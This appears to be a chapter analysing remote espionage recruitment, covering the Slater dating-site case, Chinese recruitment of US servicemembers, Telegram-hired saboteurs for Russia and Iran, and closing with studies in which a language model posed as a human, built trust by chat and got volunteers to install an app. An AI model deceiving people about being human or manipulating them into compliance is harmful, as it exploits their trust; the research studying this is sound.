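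The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen escaped detection mainly because the FBI's security was weak, not because he was a "master spy". In 25 years at the FBI, he never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB and repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address, unnoticed because nobody checked the search logs. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in the Hanssens' home, and the supervisor did nothing. When the FBI did search seriously for a mole, it spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer.

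The review's explanation is more convincing. Hanssen avoided meetings, but the FBI could still have caught him in several other ways, and an ordinary check of his bank account or computer searches would probably have exposed him. His anonymity did help in one respect, because a Russian who betrayed the case could not give the FBI his name.

Someone did eventually betray the operation. In 2000 the FBI obtained original Russian records of the case, together with a plastic bag that Hanssen had used to wrap a package, which had two of his fingerprints on it. A recording of one of the 1986 telephone calls had also survived, and two colleagues recognised his voice. The letters also helped identify him. He had quoted the same crude remark by General Patton to his handlers in 1991 and 2000, and an FBI colleague remembered hearing it from him at work.

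## David Slater: secrets passed through a dating site

Robert Hanssen's handlers ran him by letter but never had to persuade him to spy. David Slater's case comes closer to showing whether text can persuade someone to. In early 2022 Slater was a civilian employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which oversees American nuclear weapons. Over about two months he gave secret information about the war in Ukraine to someone he knew through a foreign dating site. The person claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

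Slater knew the rules for protecting classified information. He had retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020, after 39 years of active and reserve duty, according to Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025). He started at Strategic Command in August 2021. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists seven courses on protecting information that he took over three days that month, two of them on counterintelligence. From February 2022 he attended briefings on the war that were classified up to top secret.

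The indictment, filed on 21 February 2024, charged him with one count of conspiring to disclose national defence information and two counts of disclosing it. On 10 July 2025 he pleaded guilty to the conspiracy, and prosecutors dropped the other two counts. Karnowski (2025) reports in *64-year-old retired Army officer who used foreign online dating site pleads guilty* that prosecutors and his lawyers had agreed on a range of 70 to 87 months in prison. On 8 October a federal judge gave him 70 months, a $25,000 fine and a year of supervision after his release.

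### Nine messages

The indictment quotes nine of the correspondent's messages and nothing that Slater wrote. The table lists these messages with the two disclosures for which the indictment gives dates.

| Date in 2022 | Endearment or praise | Request or event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | None | Asks whether to trust an American report that all the Russian troops are now inside Ukraine |
| 11 March | "Dear" | Asks what the screens in the "special room" show |
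| 15 March | "You are my secret informant love!" | Asks how his meetings went |
| 18 March | "Beloved Dave" | Asks whether NATO and President Biden have a secret plan to help |
| 23 March | "You are my secret agent. With love." | Hopes he will pass on news about an unnamed country "right away" |
| 28 March | | Slater discloses secret information about military targets |
| 12 April | "Sweet Dave" | No request; calls it "great" that the supply of weapons is classified |
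| 13 April | | Slater discloses secret information about Russian military capabilities |
| 14 April | "My sweet Dave, thanks for the valuable information" | No request; mentions two American officials going to Kyiv |
| 19 April | None | Asks what NATO has planned for Putin the next day |
| 21 April | None | Asks for news from his shift in the operations centre |

The sender asks for something in seven of the nine messages, and four of those seven also contain an endearment. Prosecutors picked the nine as examples of requests, so the rest of the correspondence may have been mostly about other things.

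Slater and his correspondent were in regular contact from about February, and the first published request came on 7 March, no more than about five weeks after they started writing. The first disclosure that prosecutors charged came three weeks after that request, but Slater had been talking about his work before then. By 11 March the correspondent knew about a room with screens, and by 15 March Slater had told the correspondent that NATO members were travelling by train, before the Ukrainian news announced it. The indictment does not say whether that information was classified or whether anyone had asked him for it, and he may have been showing off.

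### A recruitment without a pitch

If this was a recruitment, the correspondent could assess Slater's access with little effort. His answers about his meetings and shifts would show what he was in a position to see, and public events confirmed some of what he said, including his story about the train. Courthouse News points out that a US senator and a US representative travelled to Ukraine on 14 April, the day the correspondent thanked him for information about the two officials. The correspondent could check at least some of his information against television news, whereas the CIA had needed satellite photographs and intercepted communications to check what Adolf Tolkachev supplied.

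The development stage overlapped with this. The correspondent was affectionate and curious about Slater's day, and remembered when he was working. In an ordinary recruitment, a case officer spends months building this kind of relationship before asking for a first small document. Slater's correspondent expressed affection and asked for information in the same period, sometimes in the same sentence.

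None of the published messages contains a pitch. The closest they come is two nicknames, "secret informant" on 15 March and "secret agent" eight days later, which read like a private joke. A target who receives a pitch has to weigh prison against whatever the service is offering, but he can leave a joke unanswered. Slater could therefore have drifted into disclosing secrets without ever agreeing to spy. But he cannot have been wholly unaware of what he was doing, because he accepted in his plea agreement that he had reason to believe the information could be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

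The handling was minimal. The correspondent set tasks by asking questions, but none of the published messages include advice on how Slater could protect himself, and he used email and the dating site's messaging service. According to the indictment, both the correspondence and his work in a classified space ended around April 2022. It doesn't specify which ended first, whether investigators intervened, or how they found him.

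### Liking, and the principles that don't fit

Of the six RASCLS principles, liking fits the messages best. The correspondent praised Slater, used pet names and took an interest in his work. But sincere messages between people who met on a dating site would almost always show liking too, so it is poor evidence of a deliberate technique.

The principle of commitment and consistency fits this case reasonably well. Slater told the correspondent about a train journey, got a nickname for it, and within two weeks was passing on information about military targets. Someone who has enjoyed being called a secret informant may find it awkward to start refusing questions. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but without his replies there is no way to tell whether the nicknames affected him.

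The other four fit badly. The correspondent claimed no authority and instead treated Slater as the expert, asking him on 7 March whether a report could be trusted. There was no social proof, because nobody mentioned other people who had done the same thing. By scarcity, Burkett means a deadline on something the target wants, so the phrase "right away" doesn't qualify, as no published message threatens to withdraw anything from Slater. Slater also had no favour to return, unless his correspondent's affection counts as one, in which case reciprocation would be hard to tell apart from liking.

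MICE doesn't explain Slater's motive any better, because Courthouse News reports that the plea hearing revealed nothing about why he did it. The court papers mention no payment. Ego is an obvious candidate, given how often the person messaging him admired his inside knowledge. So is a form of ideology, because the United States was openly backing Ukraine, and telling a Ukrainian what he knew may have felt to Slater more like helping an ally than betraying his country.

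### Who was writing

Prosecutors call the correspondent "Co-Conspirator 1" and have not said publicly whether this person was really a woman, was in Ukraine, or was connected to any intelligence service. In the Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, the US attorney for Nebraska refers only to "an unknown online personality". *Retired lieutenant colonel pleads guilty in Ukrainian ‘honeypot’ spy case* (Nieberg, 2025) describes an online honeypot operation, but the court papers do not use the term "honeypot".

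The guilty plea doesn't settle the matter either, because the law prosecutors used covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to the information. They did not have to prove that a foreign government received it.

Several kinds of people could have written the messages. A Ukrainian civilian in the fourth week of an invasion would badly want to know whether NATO had a plan. Ukrainian intelligence would want the information about Russian targets and capabilities, and Russian intelligence would want to learn how much the Americans knew. A romance scammer might have happened on a man with valuable information, though scammers usually ask for money and the correspondent never does in the nine messages. Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025) quotes the correspondent as hoping for a "very pleasant" surprise for Putin, which would suggest Russian sympathies, but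 the indictment has "very unpleasant". That wording proves little either, since a Russian officer posing as a Ukrainian would have written the same.

The court papers also do not state who wrote first or whether Slater's profile mentioned his job. A service might have picked him out because he worked at Strategic Command. Equally, a stranger might have met a lonely or bored man online and learned after a few conversations that he attended secret briefings. If a stranger met him this way and no service ever became involved, the case had no spotting stage, and Slater was never an agent as intelligence services use the word.

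### What text was enough for

The court papers contain no record of the two meeting or speaking by telephone or video. If they never met or spoke, most of the five things a meeting can do were left undone. The correspondent could judge Slater only by his words. Nobody proved to Slater who was behind the account. Nobody needed to, because he apparently did not think he was dealing with an intelligence service, and a recruiter posing as a lover is better off if that question never comes up.

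Every channel the pair used kept a record, so two years later prosecutors could quote the messages by date in their case against Slater. None of the published messages shows that he was ever frightened and needed calming.

Slater's information was easy to pass on because there was so little of it. He had heard it in briefings and could type it from memory. Unlike Tolkachev and Hanssen, he had no film or packages to hand over. Brading reports in *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* that Slater also relayed the travel plans of American officials, which would fit in a single line of text.

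An AI system could have written any of the nine messages. They are short and rather clumsy, and their most personal detail is that the sender remembers Slater's work schedule. It is less certain that an AI system could win the trust that made him answer. Researchers have tested this in an experiment modelled on romance scams.

A trained man with a top secret clearance gave away secrets within weeks to someone he apparently knew only through text, which is good evidence that this method can work. The case doesn't show how often it works, because people who ignored or reported such messages do not appear in an indictment. Someone on a dating site can write to hundreds of people for almost nothing, so the method could be worth using even if it failed 999 times in 1,000. The correspondence lasted only two months, so it also doesn't show that affection by text would keep an agent working for years.

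Other reports suggest that intelligence services think this method is worth trying. *Inside Russian-Ukrainian Tinder espionage* (Lastovyria, 2026) describes Russian spying through dating apps and a Ukrainian serviceman who uses the same method. The New Indian Express reported in *IAF officer held for leaking military info after being honey-trapped* (2026) that Indian authorities arrested an air force officer over similar allegations in August 2026. These accounts do not give a failure rate either.

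### Jinchao Wei and a known service

The case of Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the USS Essex in San Diego, supplies some details missing from Slater's. According to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted Wei on social media on 14 February 2022, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state shipbuilder. Eight days later Wei told a friend that this was "quite obviously" espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact. The next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app that he thought was safer, and within a month of the first contact he had sent photographs of his ship. He later supplied about 60 technical manuals, and the officer paid him more than $12,000 over 18 months. A jury convicted him in August 2025, and he was sentenced in January 2026.

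Slater and Wei both began disclosing information within weeks of a stranger's first messages. But an intelligence service was certainly behind Wei's contact, because prosecutors showed the jury the officer's identification documents. Wei was also a full agent, with tasks, secrecy rules and regular pay. His handler used phone calls and audio messages as well as text, and gave him a computer and a phone. Wei called him "Big Brother Andy", so liking played a part here too, though prosecutors argued that Wei did it for money. The defence said that Wei had thought the man was an academic and had never asked to be paid, according to Times of San Diego (2025). Wei realised after about a week that he was being recruited and carried on, whereas Slater, if he was being recruited at all, may not have known it.

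Wei and the officer had probably still not met after eleven months. In January 2023, when Wei had already sent dozens of manuals, the officer offered to fly him and his mother to China so they could meet in person, according to The Coronado Times' *U.S. Navy Sailor in San Diego Charged with Spying for China*.

Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, had a similar contact. The Department of Justice says that someone in China posing as a consulting firm's client approached him through a freelance work website, shortly after he received his top secret clearance. The timing suggests that the client chose him for his access, which nobody can say of Slater. The client first paid for analyses, then asked for manuals and other non-public material. Schultz sent at least 92 sensitive documents for about $42,000, and received a seven-year prison sentence in April 2025. He too seems to have worked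 for someone he had not met. The Daily Beast reports that he talked of "moving to Hong Kong and working for you in person".

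## Saboteurs and informants hired over Telegram by Russia and Iran

The people who wrote to David Slater, Jinchao Wei and Korbein Schultz asked about things those men could see at work. Russia and Iran also hire people online who have no access to secrets. These recruits photograph buildings, spray graffiti, burn vehicles and warehouses, and occasionally discuss murder. They often earn only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. They count as agents because they carry out covert tasks for a foreign service, though some don't know who is paying them.

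Much of the hiring happens on Telegram, a messaging app that combines encrypted private chats with channels that can broadcast to any number of subscribers. An unusually detailed account of one such recruitment comes from a British court.

### Dylan Earl and the Leyton fire

Dylan Earl lived with his parents in Leicester, worked for his father and sold cocaine. The judge's sentencing remarks, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), date his first contact with the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, to 23 June 2023, when he joined a pro-Wagner Telegram channel with 47 other members. After Wagner's failed mutiny that month, the Russian leadership took direct control of the group, and one of its new roles was to find people in Europe who would act for Russia. European Pravda's *Media: Wagner Group recruiters shift focus* (2026), summarising a Financial Times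 report, says this work went to recruiters who had persuaded young men from rural Russia to fight in Ukraine.

Earl was soon in touch with two Telegram profiles called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Grey Zone, a channel with more than 500,000 subscribers that served as Wagner's mouthpiece, carried at least eight advertisements for Privet Bot in 2023 and 2024. They invited people in Europe to join the fight against Ukraine's Western supporters by writing to the profile. The judge does not say that Earl answered one. The BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reports that Earl told his handler he was keen to carry out a series of "missions". The handler told him to watch *The Americans*, a television drama about Cold War spies, and use it as a manual.

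The handler seems to have known little about what Earl could do. On 16 March 2024 Privet Bot asked him whether he could get into bank accounts holding money meant for Ukraine, or get hold of frozen Russian funds. Earl was a 20-year-old cocaine dealer, and a case officer who had assessed him would hardly have expected him to manage either, but the handler lost nothing by asking.

Four days later Earl offered the first mission to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick airport. The target was a pair of warehouses in Leyton, east London, where two companies handled deliveries to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. Reeves did not know what the warehouses were for. He recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college, and Mensah recruited two more men. They set the fire that night, and Mensah streamed it live to Earl. A lorry driver who was in his cab beside the building tried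 to put it out, and people in nearby flats had to leave. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million in damage.

| | Who recruited or approached him | What he was to be paid | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Wagner contacts on Telegram | £9,000 | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
| Jake Reeves | Earl | £8,000 | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Nii Mensah | Reeves | £20,000 | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
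| Jakeem Rose | Mensah | Not stated | 8 years 10 months in custody, 1 year on licence |
| Ugnius Asmena | Mensah | Not stated | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Ashton Evans | Earl, for a later attack that never happened | £25,000 | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |

Evans had first contacted Earl to buy cocaine. The court sentenced Evans for drug dealing and for failing to tell the police what he knew. Earl's total sentence also includes two years for drug offences.

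The sums in the table are hard to reconcile. Earl's figure comes from the BBC, and Reeves's and Mensah's come from what they told probation officers. Either Wagner had set aside separate money for the team, or people in the chain were promising money they did not have. Mensah began chasing payment soon after the fire, and there is no evidence that he was ever paid. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. The judge says Earl's handlers thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full, while the BBC reports that they paid him less because he had gone ahead early without their approval.

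They kept using him anyway. His next target was Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian businessman in London who criticises Vladimir Putin. Earl and Reeves discussed kidnapping him and attacking his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair, and Earl had someone film the premises. Reeves, who now knew that Wagner was behind the work, approached Mensah again. This time Privet Bot insisted on knowing the place and time in advance. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week.

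The judge found that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and suspected that his pro-Russian remarks were role play. *More of the Same: Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, instead places him in its category of ideological "believers". The judge's view deserves more weight because she had read his messages and the psychiatric reports. She also thought he believed he was involved in something significant, which would count as ego or excitement under MICE.

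### Israelis who worked for Iran

Israel has prosecuted many more people for this kind of work. The Shin Bet, its domestic security service, counted 13 serious Iranian espionage cases in 2024, with indictments against 27 Israelis, according to Iran International. For 2025 it reported 25 people indicted and 120 incidents thwarted, according to The Jerusalem Post. It also said that Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies rose by 400 percent in 2024 and again in 2025, which would be 25 times as many in two years. But the number of people indicted hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the increase may be mostly in attempts.

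Israeli authorities arrested nearly 100 people on suspicion of spying for Iran in the two years to October 2026, according to Lior Shalev (2026) in *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז*. They included soldiers, religious students, immigrants from the former Soviet Union, and a 13-year-old boy whose handler wanted pictures of an air defence battery. Courts had sentenced only eight by then, most of them for contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offence than espionage. The longest sentence was thirteen and a half years. Shalev also counts 197 indictments since October 2023, but that figure includes alleged work for any of Israel's enemies.

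Some of the first tasks hardly looked like spying. One young man had to buy and photograph a packet of cigarettes, and another had to film a hotel lobby, according to New Lines Magazine, which draws on reporting by the newspaper Haaretz. Haaretz called most of the detainees "clueless". They thought they had answered real job offers, and few earned more than several hundred dollars.

The tasks could become much more serious. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reports that prosecutors accused Vladislav Victorsson, a 30-year-old from Ramat Gan, of hiding money and setting vehicles on fire for an Iranian operative, and of agreeing to consider an assassination. Investigators said that seven young men from East Jerusalem had orders to kill a nuclear scientist and a mayor. ICCT found the same progression among Russia's saboteurs, who often started with simple tasks for very small payments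 and moved on to better-paid arson or bombings. Burkett's principle of commitment and consistency could explain this progression, since a person who has already taken money for a photograph may find the next request harder to refuse, but rising pay could explain it just as well.

In December 2026 prosecutors charged five Israelis aged 19 to 22 over about two months' work for a Telegram contact who called himself "Advokat auto". NEWSru.co.il's *Названы имена пятерых русскоязычных израильтян, обвиняемых в сотрудничестве с иранской разведкой* (2026) summarises the indictment, which accuses the group of photographing a naval base, a marina and the home of a security official who specialised in Iran, in return for cryptocurrency. Another assignment was allegedly to leave chlorine in a hiding place. Unlike the people Haaretz described, these five allegedly knew they were dealing with an enemy agent,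 and two of their chat groups were called "Agent007" and "Agent 0,7". Friends and relatives also knew about the contact, according to Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026). No court has yet tested these charges.

### The shortened cycle

When a service advertises work, candidates identify themselves by replying, so the service doesn't have to find them. They resemble volunteers like Adolf Tolkachev, except that the service has invited them and most can offer only their time and their willingness to break the law.

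The CIA kept Tolkachev waiting for more than a year because he might have been a dangle, a false volunteer sent by the other side. A handler who hires through an anonymous profile has much less to fear from a false recruit. A police officer posing as one may learn what the service wants to attack and prevent the attack, but cannot follow the handler or have him expelled. The judge in Earl's case observed that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

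The service then assesses a recruit mostly through the first small task. Someone who sends back a photograph of a hotel lobby has shown they can follow an instruction, and if they never reply, the service has lost almost nothing. But the service learns little about the recruit's judgment or discretion this way. Earl passed his test with the Leyton fire, but he had acted without permission, and he then offered the next job to a drug customer.

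The development stage almost disappears in these cases. George Kisevalter spent years building a relationship with Pyotr Popov, and even Slater's correspondent sent endearments. The messages quoted in Earl's case are about jobs and prices, with some flattery in the talk of missions and the spy drama. Privet Bot also asked him to find others who were "our kindred spirit". But the handlers didn't need Earl to confide in them or think of them as friends.

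Handlers who recruit over Telegram rely on money instead of trust, and it works poorly. A case officer who has known an agent for years can ask them to wait for payment, or to take a risk on the officer's word. Earl's handlers could offer only the next fee, and they had just failed to pay the last one in full. Earl, in turn, exaggerated his contacts to Wagner, whose replies suggest that it sometimes realised this. Reeves later said he had discussed the Mayfair attacks only to get the money he was owed for Leyton, and Evans said he was misleading Earl to get a refund for bad cocaine. Both men had good reason to say this after their arrest, but it is plausible that nearly everyone in the chain was deceiving someone.

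The handlers also had little control once a job began. Mensah's live video showed Earl what was happening, but nobody in Russia could stop it. In a Lithuanian case that ICCT describes, the network behind two failed arson attempts sent a man to inspect the damage in person. Police also recovered enough of Earl's conversations to reconstruct both plots, even though Telegram's secret chats can delete messages on both phones and Earl had told Evans to delete the messages they exchanged on other apps.

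No handler seems to have reassured the three men before the warehouse fire. A one-night job may not require much reassurance, and the men had each other. About 90 percent of the saboteurs in ICCT's data worked with at least one other person, and friends recruited many of the youngest.

The Leyton recruitment was only partly remote. The link between Wagner and Earl was remote, and the one between Earl and Reeves seems to have been too. But Reeves knew Mensah from college, Mensah lived near Rose, and Asmena found a driver through his mother. (The jury acquitted the driver of knowing about the plan.) The people who went to the warehouse had agreed to do so for someone they knew. The operation still depended on personal trust, which Wagner left Earl's acquaintances to supply.

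### Why Iran met Moti Maman

Moti Maman, a 72-year-old businessman from Ashkelon, met his recruiters in person. He had long lived in Turkey and had business and social ties with Turks and Iranians there, according to Israel Hayom (2024). In 2024 he went to Turkey on his own initiative, and smugglers twice took him into Iran. *Israeli who spied for Iran sentenced to 10 years in prison* (Shirkani Kofman and Cohen, 2025) reports that he and Iranian intelligence officers there discussed assassinating senior Israelis, including the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They also talked about setting up cells in Russia and the United States to kill Iranian dissidents, according to Iran International.

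Maman asked for a million dollars. The officers gave him several thousand, according to the judges' decision quoted by Israel National News. He reportedly went no further because they would not pay an advance. "I don't know what would have happened if they had brought me money," he told his interrogators. Israeli police and the Shin Bet arrested him that August. In April 2025 a court sentenced him to ten years after a plea deal, two years fewer than prosecutors had requested, according to Ynet News' *Israeli sentenced to 10 years in prison for spying for Iran*. He later appealed to the Supreme Court.

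Iran has not explained why it went to the trouble of meeting Maman in person, so its reasons can only be inferred. The seriousness of the task cannot be the only reason, since Victorsson was apparently asked to consider a killing without having to travel. Maman was also unusually easy to meet, because he was already visiting a country that borders Iran and knew people who could make introductions. He took most of the risk, since the officers could stay in Iran, where Israeli surveillance was far less of a threat to them than the KGB had been to the CIA's officers in Moscow.

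Meeting in person also let each side check the other. A plot to assassinate a prime minister would be a disaster for Iran if the man offering to help were a dangle, and officers who can question him for hours are more likely to find out. Maman had as much reason to doubt the Iranians. A stranger on Telegram can credibly promise a few hundred dollars and pay it the same week, but a promise of a million is hard to believe. In Iran, Maman could see that real officials were making the offer.

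Crossing the border was a test of how serious he was, because it was a crime under Israeli law. The court later convicted him of this and one other crime. The crossing also gave the officers something they could use against him, though there is no evidence that they did.

The meetings did not produce a working agent, but they may still have been useful to the officers, who learned that Maman wanted a very large sum before he would do anything and did not pay it. If they had paid him through Telegram, they might have lost more money before learning this. The case is weak evidence that a meeting can persuade someone, and somewhat better evidence that an intelligence service still wants to meet people face to face before trusting them with something important.

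### How many plots fail

ICCT and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, counted 151 Russian-linked incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, including foiled plots. Poland had the most, with 31, followed by France with 20. Their first report counted 110 incidents. Of the 41 added since, 29 happened before the second half of 2025, so part of the rise comes from late discovery.

ICCT's researchers identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 percent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had a criminal record and 26 were clearly pro-Kremlin, but almost all wanted payment. Only 25 were 21 or younger, so Earl's group was unusually young. *Russia's low-level agents*, which uses a separate dataset of 145 people active between 2022 and 2025, also found that most were men and that their average age was in the mid-thirties. About half of the perpetrators in the ICCT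 study did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled there to do the job, often for a few hundred euros, and left immediately afterwards.

ICCT does not say how many of the 172 were hired online. Some heard about the work from friends or fellow prisoners, and some Ukrainian refugees heard about it from prewar acquaintances who now worked for Russian military intelligence. The figures therefore cover low-paid saboteurs in general, not only those hired online.

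Only the first report, which ran to July 2025, gives a failure rate. According to DW, the perpetrators carried out 89 of the 110 acts and the authorities foiled the other 21, or 19 percent. The researchers warned that the true number of foiled plots was probably much higher, because intelligence services do not always disclose them. European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. If that is also true of the attacks in this report, the services would have stopped at least 90, most of them missing from the public count.

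Most of the known sabotage had caused minimal damage by late 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russia wants to drain Europe's resources with its sabotage actions*, an account of an Associated Press investigation.

The share of plots that end in arrest is even harder to establish. ICCT gives no figure, and one based on its 172 perpetrators would mean little, because researchers usually learn a saboteur's name from an investigation. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible. The Israeli figures cover only people who were caught, so they would omit an Israeli who photographed a base for Iran, took the money and stopped.

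### Acceptable losses and poor recruits

Remote hiring may work in these cases because the service can lose the people it hires without serious harm. After 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Cole (2026), in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*, reports figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded hybrid incidents in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. The total number of incidents rose over the same period.

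Failed attacks can also be useful to Russia because they create fear, use up security resources and test how governments respond, according to Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026). That may be true, but the theory is hard to disprove because it counts almost any result as a Russian success. Russia's continued use of sabotage is better evidence that the method is useful to it, since it would probably have cut back if it thought the method was failing. Sabotage linked to its intelligence services rose by 16 percent in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

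The other reading is that services that hire this way get only unreliable people without access to secrets. The Leyton case supports this fairly well. The team dropped a knife at the scene, acted without approval and left a trail of messages, and the arrests ended the Mayfair plot. Novinite reports that European intelligence services gradually mapped the wider network of Wagner recruiters after the British case, and that using Wagner as an intermediary made Russia's operations less competent and less secret. In Israel, the detainees Haaretz described had no access to classified information.

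Some people reached this way do appear to have access to sensitive information. In July 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a man who had served in a classified army unit. Cohen and Ben Kimon (2026), in *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran*, report that he allegedly tried to pass on information and that his contact asked him to recruit another soldier. The six people arrested before the December indictment also included a soldier. Someone claiming to be in the British armed forces contacted Earl and offered to get information. These cases show that a service hiring widely will occasionally reach someone useful, though they do not yet show that it gets much from such people.

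Both readings are largely right, because they concern different kinds of work. Burning a warehouse requires no access, so Russia can tolerate recruits who are careless, greedy or caught within weeks. To steal secrets, a service needs someone in a particular job, who is hard to replace. Wei and Schultz had access, and their recruiters also worked remotely, but those recruiters approached them individually and kept them working for months. The poor quality of the Telegram recruits is therefore probably due more to open advertising and hurried assessment than to the lack of a face-to-face meeting.

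The recruits bear most of the consequences. Earl received 15 years in custody for the Leyton fire and the Mayfair plot, while whoever wrote as Privet Bot was not on trial. Earl said he earned €5,000 for the fire.

An AI system could plausibly have done much of that person's work, which consisted of answering strangers, offering tasks, checking photographs and haggling over fees. But neither the sentencing remarks, ICCT's analysis nor the reports of the December indictment mention any use of AI. The name Privet Bot isn't evidence of automation, because "privet" is Russian for "hello" and the judge treats the profile as one of Wagner's human proxies. Iranian handlers wrote to Israelis in Hebrew, which either a language model or a Hebrew speaker could have helped them do. A recruit who saw only short messages about jobs and money would have had little chance of telling whether a person or an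 AI wrote them.

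## Text, voice and video: can a machine win a stranger's trust?

Dylan Earl's handlers on Telegram offered him money and didn't need much of his trust. A recruiter who wants secrets usually needs more, because the target has a career to lose and has to believe the recruiter will be careful. Case officers build that trust over months of lunches. Researchers have recently begun to test whether a language model can build trust by text.

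### A week of chat with two strangers

In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues imitated the befriending. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were people. One was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025.

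The human partners came from the same university, did the work as part of their jobs and had six hours of training. They and the AI system followed similar plans, based on scammers' playbooks, and moved from light conversation to more personal subjects. The researchers ruled out romance, calls and pictures. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Twenty-two people finished the study. In a questionnaire afterwards, they reported more trust in the AI system than in the human partner (p = 0.007). If the two partners had inspired equal trust, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The result was clearest for emotional trust and a feeling of connection, and less certain for reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise.

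An agent needs a reliable case officer at least as much as a warm one. During the week, the AI system sometimes made mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name, and a remark about being forgetful was enough to smooth things over. An agent such as Adolf Tolkachev would have been less willing to excuse a case officer who forgot where they had agreed to meet.

One participant called the AI system "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say". Participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of all the messages they wrote. Part of its advantage may have been that it never got bored, while a person who has to chat with strangers for a week as part of a job might. Robert Hanssen's complaint about the SVR's silence suggests that this would also be an advantage in handling agents.

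### Ten people and four

When the partners asked about the app, 46 percent of the participants (10 of 22) complied with the AI system's request and 18 percent (4 of 22) complied with the human partner's.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but whether it is depends on how many people complied with only one partner, which the percentages don't show. Everyone received both requests, and people who agreed to both or refused both don't help compare the partners. If all 4 people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI system's, then 6 people complied only with the AI system and nobody complied only with the human, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If none of the 4 complied with the AI system, the split is 10 to 4 and p is about 0.18. Even one person who complied only with the human would raise p to 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The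 compliance result, which is the one a recruiter cares about, is therefore less firm than the trust result.

The two requests also differed. The AI system recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, each under its own pretext, so some of the gap may only reflect which app people preferred. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. If all ten count as refusals, the rates fall to 31 and 13 percent.

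The human partners had six hours' training, so comparing the AI system with them also reveals little about how it would do against a professional. The researchers expect that real scammers, who have months of practice, would have outperformed these partners. An experienced case officer probably would have too.

A less obvious limit is that the university did some of the recruiter's work. It introduced the partners, who identified themselves as part of the study, and it paid volunteers a small sum for finishing, so nobody had to persuade a stranger to answer a first message or to keep answering. Of the five things a meeting can do, the university had in effect already done one, which was to prove who stood behind the offer. Each partner could observe the volunteer only through text, and both conversations were recorded. The only thing handed over was a link to an app, and there was no frightened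 volunteer to calm.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because some participants had wondered during the week whether their partner was an AI, and nearly all of those had decided that it was human. That explanation is plausible, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so people could evidently see a difference once they had a reason to look for one. An official with counterintelligence training should be looking from the first message, but David Slater started answering his correspondent's questions even though he had taken two counterintelligence courses the summer before.

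### Closeness to someone who is not listening

Twenty-two people are too few to settle much, but a larger experiment found something similar. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany spend about 15 minutes taking turns answering questions with an unseen partner. The questions were either small talk or more personal. The partner's answers came from other students or from a language model playing a student. The participants then rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-point scale.

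Participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the model (4.48) than to real students (3.85) after the personal questions. After small talk, they felt closer to the real students (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference could be chance.

Kleinert and colleagues found that the model's answers contained more about itself, its feelings and other people than the human partners' answers did, and that participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of this. Good listening cannot explain why people felt closer to the model, because the researchers had collected all the answers in advance and no partner, human or machine, could have taken in what a participant wrote. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because they rest on the answers of six invented characters and six real students, and the model's answers were collected in February 2024. Still, the experiment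 suggests that an AI system can create some of the feeling of a friendship with very little skill.

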